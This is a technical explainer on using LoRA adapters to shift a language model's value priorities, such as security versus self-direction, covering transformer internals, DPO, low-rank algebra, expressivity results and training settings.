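# Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a way to steer the values of a language model

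## Values, dispositions and ways of changing them in a language model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for changing how a large language model behaves without retraining all of it. The model's original weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay frozen, and training adjusts a much smaller set of new numbers, called an adapter. The adapter's owner can store it separately from the model and add or remove it. Many adapters have practical uses, such as giving a model a house style or a specialist vocabulary. Researchers have also used them to make a model give more or less weight to particular values, such as security or independence.

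Whether a LoRA adapter can change a language model's values depends partly on how its matrices alter the model and partly on what "values" could mean for software. A model trained to rate security as unimportant will probably do so on the next survey, but it may still tell a worried user to keep a safe job.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, a network pretrained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given the question "Should I leave my secure job?", a base model might continue with an answer, or with more questions as if from the same forum thread. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good answers, and often then on human judgements of which answer is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*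 that models tuned on instructions also handle instructions outside the training set.

Most experiments on values start from instruction-tuned models with under 10 billion parameters. The adapter therefore acts on tendencies the model learned in earlier training. The results may not hold for base models or much larger ones.

Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in the same model). Each layer holds two main modules. Attention moves information between positions in the text: at each token it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and brings in a weighted mix of what they carry. The feed-forward module works on each position by itself. It expands the vector to a greater width, applies a non-linear function and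 projects the result back down. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{FeedForward}(x)$$

The formula leaves out a normalisation step. Engineers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and anything a researcher might want to call the model's values has to show up in those probabilities. (One of the weight matrices in attention bears the name "value matrix". The name has nothing to do with values in the human sense.)

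### What can count as a model's value

Researchers can study a model's values without making claims about inner experience if they use "values" to mean patterns in output. The evidence can come from how a model rates statements about what matters, how it chooses between options that favour different values, and how it carries out a task in which some steps serve one value at the expense of another. In this sense, a model favours security if its ratings, choices or conduct lean towards security more than a comparison model's do.

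The psychological definition of values is useful even for software because it separates values from attitudes and norms, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. By that standard, a leaning that appears on only one questionnaire is hardly a value. The term "value disposition" means a tendency to favour a value across formats and situations, and under pressure, not only in the format used for training.

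### The Schwartz values and their questionnaire

Much of the work on values in language models takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His original theory has ten values, which *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) groups under four broader headings.

| Broader heading | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
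| | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge |
| | Hedonism (borders on self-enhancement) | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards |
| | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society |
| | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break rules |
| | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs |
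| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to one |
| | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature |

The values form a circle. Neighbours, such as achievement and power, have compatible motives, so one action can serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict, so pursuing one tends to obstruct the other. Self-direction, which expresses growth and independence, lies in a region opposed to security, which expresses self-protection. Because the circle is continuous, researchers can divide it more finely, and a refined version has 19 values (security, for example, splits into personal and societal). *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) presents evidence for the theory from 82 countries.

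Researchers usually measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Its revised form has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values, and each item describes a person in one sentence. One item for self-direction is "It is important to her to form her views independently." In the version most language-model studies use, respondents rate how much the person is like them from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

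To score the answers, the researcher averages the respondent's ratings for each value, then subtracts their average over all items. Someone who averages 4.0 overall and 5.0 on self-direction scores +1.0 on self-direction, but someone who rates nearly every item 5 scores about zero there. The resulting list of scores, called a value profile, shows the respondent's priorities, which matter when two values conflict.

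A model's answers to a values questionnaire may not form a coherent profile. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the revised questionnaire repeatedly to six models. With plain instructions, the answers either hardly varied between runs or contradicted each other on items for the same value. When a short added instruction told the model to answer as a person who holds a named value, the values next to it on the circle also scored high and the distant ones scored low, although the instruction mentioned neither.

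The gap between a model and people is the sum of squared differences between their maps of values, in which values whose ratings rise and fall together lie close. For Llama 3.1 8B, at the setting with the least randomness, the gap fell from 0.80 under the plain prompt to 0.18 under the value prompt. So models have picked up the structure of human values from somewhere in their training. The result is also a reason to be careful about what a coherent value profile shows, because one added instruction produced it without changing the weights.

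### One question, two answers

A language model can give two competent answers that use the same facts and contain no errors, but differ in the weight they give to security and self-direction. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a dull but permanent job with a good pension. She has eight months of savings and an idea for a small design studio. The model could advise her to keep the job, try the studio at weekends and reconsider once her savings cover a full year. It could also advise her to resign, because eight months is long enough to test the idea and staying means more years on somebody else's plan.

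Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, report a similar case, except that care for others favours the opposite choice. A user has been offered a six-month, fully funded residency with no boss, but three older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on the user's help. Without personalisation, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B recommended staying. The paper calls this the "base model", though it is not one in the sense used above. The researchers then tried to align the model with a profile high in achievement and self-direction, and prompting, activation steering and a LoRA adapter each shifted its advice toward taking the residency. They chose the example as an illustration, so it shows that one model can give either recommendation but is weak evidence of how often the advice changes.

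### Five tests of depth

Suppose someone trains the model in the running case to favour self-direction, and its survey answers change as intended. Five tests help show whether its disposition has changed too.

1. Unseen questions in the same format. The researcher holds back some value statements during training and asks for ratings of them afterwards. Success rules out memorised answers. It leaves open a narrow rule, such as "write a low digit when the statement sounds like security".
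2. A new format. The researcher drops the rating scale and asks for advice, or for a verdict on a story. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, use posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses a friend a large loan. A model that gives security less weight should shift some probability toward blaming the writer.
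3. Action in a task. The model has to do something, such as choose moves in a text game or manage the user's budget and correspondence. The question is whether it drafts the resignation letter or sets up the savings plan.
4. Pressure to revert. The user objects, or a new instruction asks for the cautious answer the model used to give. A change that vanishes at the first objection was shallow.
5. Further training. Someone fine-tunes the model again on unrelated material, say customer-service dialogues, and the researcher repeats the measurements.

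The pressure test is hard to interpret because a model sometimes has good reason to change its answer. An assistant should adapt when a user explains that her mother depends on her salary, and one that didn't would be stubborn, which is different from having a stable value. In a fair version of the test, the user insists without adding relevant facts. The further-training test is also hard to interpret, because enough training will alter almost anything, but it can measure how much training the change withstands, and of what kind.

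All five tests need a suitable comparison model. Nie and colleagues, who ran versions of the tests on unseen questions, new formats and action, trained a control on the same survey prompts with the original ratings left in place. Without this control, a shift could come from practice at filling in surveys. The tests also can't be ranked so that passing one implies passing those below it. A model could change its advice without changing its ratings, and in Nie and colleagues' experiments ratings for conformity fell without a corresponding change in verdicts on the relevant posts.

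### Ways of changing the answer

Methods for moving a model from one answer to the other differ in the signal that drives the change and in which numbers they change. Two of them do not change the weights.

Prompting puts the desired value into the text the model reads, for instance "this user cares most about independence". It needs no training, and its direct influence ends when that text is removed.

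Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model generates text: $h \leftarrow h + c\,v$, where $h$ is the stream at some layer, $v$ is the vector and $c$ sets its strength. To find $v$, researchers run the model on pairs of texts, one that expresses the value and one that doesn't, and extract a direction from the differences in activations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh made one vector per layer for each Schwartz value and added the relevant vectors at a range of middle-to-late layers.

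The remaining methods train the model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses questions paired with written answers and raises the probability of each answer, token by token. In the running case, the answer might be advice to keep the post, or just a "6" beside a statement about stability. The data contain no explicit examples of what to avoid.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scorer assigns each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. When the scorer is a second network fitted to human comparisons of answers (a reward model), the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its usual objective is

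$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this training. The second term penalises drift from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

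Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and removes both the reward model and the sampling of answers during training. Each example is a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the known solution of the objective above, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

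$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. A standard model of human preference, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers one answer to another by the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the number of times likelier an answer is under the model in training than under the reference model. Then

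$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts from the reference model, both ratios equal 1, the bracket inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If the chosen answer then becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls only to about 0.626, so training still pushes the model strongly in the same direction. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on sentiment, summaries and dialogue.

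Swapping $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the formula reverses the direction of training, so the same paired answers about secure jobs can train a model toward security or toward self-direction. Because the loss depends on a difference between the two answers, it can fall while both become less likely, provided the likelihood of the rejected one drops faster. Success on the training pairs therefore does not guarantee that the model will write the chosen kind of answer when it generates its own text.

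SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO do not determine which weights to update. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, every new variant is then a separate file of about 16 gigabytes, and training needs several times that much memory. LoRA can use the same data and losses, but it freezes the original weight matrices. For each matrix the researcher selects, it trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original.

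## How a low-rank update changes what attention and feed-forward modules do

Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices that turn one vector into another. If a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers goes in and a vector $h$ of $m$ numbers comes out, then $h = Wx$, where $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and computes the output with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, so the product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ is small, perhaps 16 when $m$ and $n$ are in the thousands. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands them to $m$, so the adapter's output depends on the input only through those $r$ numbers.

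Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA*. They divide the constant $\alpha$ by the rank to reduce the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. Under Adam, a widely used training algorithm, they treat tuning $\alpha$ as roughly equivalent to tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

### Why only B moves at first

Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is zero, so before the first training step the adapted model produces the same outputs as the original model.

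Each step moves every trainable weight against its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Write $s$ for $\alpha/r$ and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $h$. For a single input vector, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = s\,g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = s\,B^\top g\,x^\top$$

The gradient for each matrix contains the other matrix as a factor. At the first step $B$ is zero, so the gradient for $A$ is zero and $A$ does not change. $B$ does change, because $A$ is random and $Ax$ is almost never zero. Both matrices change from the second step on. If both started at zero, neither would ever change. Starting with $A$ at zero and $B$ random would also work, but *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites an analysis of very wide networks in which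 the usual initialization allows larger learning rates.

The same algebra shows how training on one prompt affects another. Suppose the first step uses a question about leaving a secure job, with input vector $x$, and plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. $B$ becomes $-\eta s\,g\,(Ax)^\top$. On some other prompt, with input vector $x'$, the adapter now adds

$$s\,BAx' = -\eta s^2\, g\,\big[(Ax)\cdot(Ax')\big]$$

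The first step of full fine-tuning would add $-\eta\,g\,(x\cdot x')$. In both cases, training on one input affects the output for another in proportion to the overlap between them, but LoRA computes that overlap after randomly compressing each input to $r$ numbers. The compression is rough, so at rank 16, two inputs of equal length with no overlap will typically appear to have about a quarter ($1/\sqrt{16}$) of the overlap that an input has with itself, with a random sign. These errors differ from matrix to matrix and partly cancel, and later steps also change $A$. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) analyses how the input directions in $A$ affect the first gradient of $B$, and its own method takes fixed directions from the model's activations.

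### Merging and removing an adapter

After training, the adapter's owner can compute $W'$ once and store it in place of $W$. The merged model has as many weights as the original and runs at the same speed. In 2021 this was an advantage over an older family of methods, also called adapters, which inserted small extra layers that the model had to run in sequence. Hu and colleagues timed two such designs on GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, and found them 21% and 30% slower than LoRA when processing one short input at a time.

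Subtracting $(\alpha/r)BA$ from the merged matrix restores $W$, apart from rounding error. The owner can also leave the adapter unmerged and compute $Wx + (\alpha/r)B(Ax)$, which requires two small extra multiplications. A service could then keep one copy of the model in memory and attach an adapter for security or one for self-direction, depending on the user. This is harder with merging, because a merged matrix holds one adapter and requests that arrive together may need different ones.

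### An adapter as a sum of pairs

Call the rows of $A$ $a_1, \dots, a_r$ and the columns of $B$ $b_1, \dots, b_r$. Then

$$BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (a_i\cdot x)\,b_i$$

Each term pairs a row $a_i$ with a column $b_i$. The row detects how well the input $x$ matches a particular direction. The product $a_i\cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in a similar direction to $a_i$, near zero when the two are nearly perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The adapter multiplies $b_i$ by this product and adds the result to the output. There is no threshold, so halving the product halves the change to the output, and a negative product reverses its direction.

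A rank-1 update is straightforward to interpret because it has only one pair of vectors. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Each adapted matrix produced a single detector value per token, so they could look up which text made that value high. One detector responded consistently to the word "Wait".

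At higher ranks the individual pairs lose their meaning, because many different $A$ and $B$ give the same product. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $Q$,

$$(BQ^{-1})(QA) = BA$$

$A$ and $B$ can change without changing the adapter's output. The simplest example is doubling $A$ and halving $B$. With two pairs, one can also replace $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$ with $(a_1 + a_2,\; b_1)$ and $(a_2,\; b_2 - b_1)$. So a researcher who finds that the first row of $A$ in a rank-16 adapter responds to talk of pensions hasn't found the adapter's "pension detector", because another equally valid version of the same adapter might have no such row. The product $BA$ and the set of input directions that the rows of $A$ span are the same in every version.

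The choice among equivalent versions matters during training. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, whose product should be 1. The starting points $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 4)$ both give a product of 4. After one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the product is 1.96 from the first starting point and −0.74 from the second. Two adapters that behave identically can therefore diverge when trained further on the same data.

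### Counting the numbers

An adapter for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has $r(m+n)$ trainable numbers, against $mn$ in the matrix itself. The published dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B give these counts for one layer at rank 16:

| Matrix | Rows × columns | Original weights | Adapter weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,072 |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 81,920 |
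| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 81,920 |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,072 |
| Gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | 294,912 |
| Up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | 294,912 |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 294,912 |

The first four matrices belong to attention and the last three to the feed-forward module. Over 32 layers, the attention adapters have 13.6 million parameters and the feed-forward adapters have 28.3 million. The total of 41.9 million is about 0.5% of the model's parameter count. At two bytes per parameter, the adapters take up 84 megabytes, while a fully fine-tuned copy of the model takes up 16 gigabytes.

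The adapter in this count has 3,584 pairs spread over 224 matrices, and all of them act on every token, so a small file can still have a large effect.

### Queries and keys: what the model attends to

What a pair can do depends on where its matrix sits. In attention, the query matrix computes from each position a vector that stands for what the position is looking for, and the key matrix computes one that stands for what the position offers. The score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

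$$S_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the width of an attention head, one of several parallel copies of the mechanism within a layer. (The formula leaves out how Llama encodes the positions of words.) The model then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. A higher score gives position $j$ a larger share of the mix.

Now add one pair to the query matrix. The score changes by

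$$\Delta S_{ij} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\cdot\frac{(a\cdot x_i)\,(b\cdot k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j$$

When the current position matches $a$, the update shifts attention towards earlier tokens whose keys match $b$. In the running case, the current position might be where the model is about to write its recommendation, and the earlier tokens include "good pension" and "eight months of savings". If the two phrases started with equal weight and the update raised the score of the savings phrase by 1, that phrase would have 2.7 times the weight of the pension phrase. Given the same message from the user, the recommendation would then draw more on the part that favours leaving.

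A pair in the key matrix raises or lowers the attention that tokens matching $a$ receive from any later position whose query matches $b$. A query update has to work with the keys that the frozen matrix produces, so if those keys don't distinguish a pension from any other benefit, no choice of $b$ will single out the pension. A key update can add that distinction. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each set of keys, which is why the key matrix has only 1,024 rows, and a change to a key affects all four.

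### Values and outputs: what attention carries over

The value matrix produces the vectors that attention mixes. The output matrix writes the combined result of all heads to the residual stream.

With $w_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, a pair in the value matrix adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_j w_{ij}\,(a\cdot x_j)\,b$$

to what a head collects. Attention in that layer goes to the same words as before, but matching words contribute something different. Suppose the words "permanent job" used to carry over a component that made reassuring continuations more likely. The update could add a component that makes talk of being tied down more likely. The model would still draw on the permanence of the job in its answer, now as a cost.

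A pair in the output matrix takes the combined result $z_i$ as input and adds $(\alpha/r)(a\cdot z_i)\,b$ directly to the residual stream. Its detector can therefore respond to a combination of things that different heads have gathered, such as a secure income and a wish to leave, whereas a value detector is applied to one position at a time. A single position's vector can still reflect the whole message up to that point, because earlier layers may already have mixed information between positions.

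The four matrices have separate roles only within a layer. Updating the value matrix in layer 10 changes the residual stream, which also changes the queries and keys that layer 11 computes.

### Feed-forward matrices: which patterns trigger which outputs

The feed-forward module in Llama has three matrices:

$$\text{FeedForward}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

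The gate and up matrices each expand the input to 14,336 numbers, one per unit. SiLU, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, is applied to the gate matrix's output. It is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones. The operation $\odot$ then multiplies the result by the up matrix's output, unit by unit, so the gate largely determines how active each unit is. The down matrix turns these activities into a vector for the residual stream.

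Updates to the gate and up matrices change which inputs activate which units. Suppose a unit would push the stream towards bold advice if active, but its gate input on the job question is −2. SiLU turns −2 into −0.24, so the unit contributes little. If a LoRA pair adds 3 to the gate input when the prompt concerns leaving a job, the input becomes 1, which SiLU turns into 0.73. The added term is linear in $x$, but SiLU is nonlinear, so the effect can be much larger on some prompts than on others.

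An update to the down matrix changes what the units in that layer write to the residual stream, but not how active they are. The update's detector reads all 14,336 activities at once. If a certain combination of units is active whenever a user describes a financial risk, a detector and its paired output direction can make that combination write less of whatever favours caution.

Li and colleagues mention a common conjecture that feed-forward layers store factual knowledge. If it is right, an adapter placed there to change only the model's values could instead change its advice by altering what it recalls, for example how often small studios fail, without changing how much weight it gives to security. The user would see the same recommendation to resign in either case, so only questions about the facts would show whether the model's recall or its values had changed.

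Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention modules and left the feed-forward modules for later work. Ward and colleagues found that their feed-forward adapters had a larger effect than their attention adapters.

### One pair and three other prompts

A rank-1 example with invented numbers shows how far a change can spread. Suppose a model has to choose between "keep the secure job" and "resign", and gives keeping the job a probability of 73%. Its log-odds for keeping the job, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, are then 1.0.

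Train a single pair in a single matrix, with $\alpha/r = 2$. On this prompt the detector value $a\cdot x$ is 0.5. Assume that one unit of $b$ in the output lowers the log-odds of the cautious answer by 1.5. The change is then

$$2 \times 0.5 \times (-1.5) = -1.5$$

and the log-odds fall from 1.0 to −0.5. The model now keeps the job with a probability of 38%.

The same pair also acts on other prompts. For simplicity, suppose that each one has a cautious and a bold answer, that the log-odds of the cautious answer again start at 1.0, and that $b$ has the same effect on those log-odds.

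| Prompt | Detector value | Log-odds after | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a secure job? | 0.50 | −0.50 | 73% → 38% |
| Cancel travel insurance? | 0.30 | 0.10 | 73% → 52% |
| Replace a tested recipe? | 0.02 | 0.94 | 73% → 72% |
| Lend out emergency savings? | −0.20 | 1.60 | 73% → 83% |

The pair shifted the advice about insurance by 21 percentage points, although it was not trained on insurance. It hardly changed the answer to the recipe question. On the last prompt, the adapter made the model more cautious, the opposite of what the training aimed for, because the input happened to have a negative dot product with $a$.

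The effect of a LoRA update spills over from one input to another to the extent that their projections through $A$ overlap. This overlap depends on the model's internal vectors, which need not follow the categories a person would use. *SOS-LoRA* (2026) explains that two inputs with the same projection through $A$ receive exactly the same contribution from the adapter, however much they differ otherwise. An adapter trained to lower the importance of job security could affect advice about insurance, vaccination or seat belts if the vectors for those prompts overlap enough with the directions in $A$. It could also fail to affect the model's answer to a question about job security in an unfamiliar format.

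Training data can narrow the overlap. If every training prompt is about a job, a detector that responds to any request for advice lowers the loss just as much as one that responds only to jobs. Adding questions about insurance and recipes, paired with the model's original answers, would penalise the broad detector. The same applies to full fine-tuning, because its first step also has more effect on inputs that overlap more with the training inputs.

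A real adapter has thousands of pairs, and later layers can amplify, cancel or redirect the effect of $b$. The sketch may still be closer to real adapters than these differences suggest. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports trained adapters that add, to a varying degree, a vector along a single direction.

### Where the low-rank idea came from

The case for such a small update began with the observation that fine-tuning a large model may need far fewer adjustable numbers than the model has weights. Hu and colleagues credit this to Li and colleagues in 2018 (a different group from the survey's) and to Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta in 2020. By their account, the 2020 work showed that a pretrained language model can still learn a task efficiently when training is confined to a small random subspace. In symbols, if $\theta_0$ stands for all the original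 weights, training adjusts only a short list $z$ in

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where $P$ is a fixed random matrix. The length of $z$ that suffices for good performance is the task's intrinsic dimension.

A low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply a low rank. Even if $z$ is a single number, $Pz$ changes every weight, and the change to any one matrix will almost certainly have full rank because it consists of random numbers. The earlier method limits how many numbers training adjusts, while LoRA limits the rank of the change to each matrix. Inspired by the earlier work, Hu and colleagues hypothesized that these changes also have low rank, and they tested this.

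The largest model tested in "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" was GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. Rank-1 adapters on the query and value matrices reached 73.4% accuracy on WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, and 91.3% on MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. Rank-64 adapters on the same matrices reached 73.5% and 91.4%. In the paper's main comparison, adapters with 37.7 million trainable numbers reached 74.0% and 91.6%, against 73.8% and 89.5% for full fine-tuning. A rank-4 adapter on the query and value matrices took 35 megabytes of storage, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

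A very low rank was enough for those two tasks, but both have short answers that are right or wrong, unlike career advice. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task. For example, they thought retraining the whole model could do better on a task in a language the model never saw in pretraining.

Hu and colleagues found that a rank-4 update to the query matrix in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers mostly strengthened directions that the original matrix contained but gave little weight to, by a factor of about 21. If updates for values work in the same way, an adapter for self-direction would strengthen a tendency the model had already learned in pretraining. One matrix in one model is weak evidence for this, though the idea fits the finding of Rozen and colleagues that a short instruction can draw out a coherent value profile without further training.

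### What a given rank can represent

Good results at rank 1 on two benchmarks don't show the most that an adapter of a given rank could do. Zeng and Lee (2023) proved the first general results on this question in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*. They ask when an adapter can turn a frozen network into a different target network.

Their simplest case has no non-linear functions. The frozen network is a chain of $L$ square matrices, and the target is a single matrix $\overline{W}$. Let $E$ be the difference between them:

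$$E = \overline{W} - W_L\cdots W_1$$

If every matrix in the chain gets an adapter of rank at most $R$, then under a mild condition the smallest possible error is

$$\min \big\|(W_L+\Delta W_L)\cdots(W_1+\Delta W_1) - \overline{W}\big\|_2 = \sigma_{RL+1}(E)$$

The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the difference $E$ measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. The ranks of adapters in a chain add up, so $L$ adapters of rank $R$ can remove the $RL$ strongest directions of $E$, leaving an error of $\sigma_{RL+1}$. The match is exact once $R$ is at least the rank of $E$ divided by $L$. In an experiment with matrices of width 16 and a chain of two, the error came close to zero at rank 8, as the formula predicts.

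For networks with ordinary non-linear layers, a rank of

$$R \ge \text{width} \times \frac{\text{depth of target}}{\text{depth of frozen network}}$$

is enough for an exact match. For a transformer and a target of the same size, a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the vector for each token) is enough. The half is what the linear case gives for a chain of two, and attention contains such chains: queries meet keys in the score, and the output matrix follows the value matrix.

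Half the embedding size of Llama 3.1 8B is 2,048, or 128 times the rank in the count above. At that rank, the adapter for a square matrix has $2{,}048 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096)$ numbers, as many as the matrix itself, so LoRA saves nothing. But the guarantee covers every possible target, including models that have nothing in common with the starting one. Zeng and Lee's more detailed version replaces the embedding size with a measure of the gap between the two models, so a target close to the starting model needs a lower rank. A model that gives the same advice on most subjects and different advice about secure jobs may well be such a target. Nobody can measure the gap in advance, because we know only how the target should behave, and many sets of weights would produce that behavior.

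The theorem doesn't directly apply to a real Llama model. The proof for transformers omits skip connections, the additions to the residual stream that every current model has. It also assumes that the adapter can change bias terms, the constants added after each matrix multiplication, which the LoRA formula leaves unchanged. And it gives no estimate of the error for a transformer whose adapter is below the threshold, as practically all value adapters are.

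The theorem shows that a suitable adapter exists. Gradient descent on a few thousand examples may not find it, or may find another that fits the examples equally well but gives different advice about insurance.

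## Choosing modules, rank, scale and learning rate

Anyone who trains an adapter to favour self-direction has to choose which matrices to adapt, the rank, the size of $\alpha$ and the learning rate. These choices interact. Two researchers could train the same model on the same answers about secure jobs but choose different settings, and one could get a model that has hardly changed while the other gets one that advises everyone to leave a secure job.

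Most of the careful evidence on these settings comes from instruction following, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, and only some of it transfers to values. The update is computed the same way for any training data, but the best place for an adapter may depend on what it has to learn.

### Ranks from 1 to 512

The broadest test is *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. To find out when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning, they trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 on Tulu 3, a dataset of instructions with answers, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. For every setting, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the best. They measured log loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so they did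 not have to grade the models' own answers.

High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning produced nearly the same learning curves, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed the same line at first and then learned more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. Baseten (2025), a company that sells model hosting, saw a similar limit in a model that writes up medical consultations. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, while rank 8 and above kept up.

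LoRA also performed worse than full fine-tuning with large batches. Each training step averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and on a set of 10,000 examples, the gap widened as the batch grew. Raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that the product $BA$ is harder to optimise than $W$ itself. Both methods did best with small batches, so the problem is easy to avoid. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results with the company's software, recommends batches of fewer than 32 examples.

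Raising the rank adds little computation. For a square matrix of width $N$, full fine-tuning needs about $3N^2$ multiplications per token, while LoRA needs $2N^2 + 6Nr$ because it doesn't compute a gradient for $W$. At a width of 4,096, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning when the rank is 16, and 79% as many when it is 256.

These experiments measured loss and, in a separate set of runs, performance on mathematics. A model with a lower loss on instruction data predicts the reference answers better, but two models with the same loss could still give a user opposite advice about her job.

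### A learning rate ten times higher

Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning (a fitted formula put the ratio at 9.8). Thinking Machines Lab has preliminary evidence that the ratio is closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. The ratio may be higher for short runs because $B$ starts at zero, so changes to $A$ have little effect until $B$ has grown. The same learning rate therefore changes the model less per step early in training, which is where a short run spends most of its steps.

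Nobody has a good explanation for why the ratio is ten. One derivation predicts that it equals the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which gives 64 for Llama 3.1 8B with $\alpha = 32$.

The *LoRA Primer*, Thinking Machines Lab's user guide, warns that people often reuse their learning rate from full fine-tuning and then conclude that LoRA works poorly. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) show how much the learning rate can affect this comparison. They trained classifiers with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 random seeds per setting. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher than LoRA. They then used the same search to choose both methods' learning rates for one of their two architectures, an encoder (a model that reads the whole prompt at once). With those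 rates, the two methods performed equivalently, within a margin fixed before the runs.

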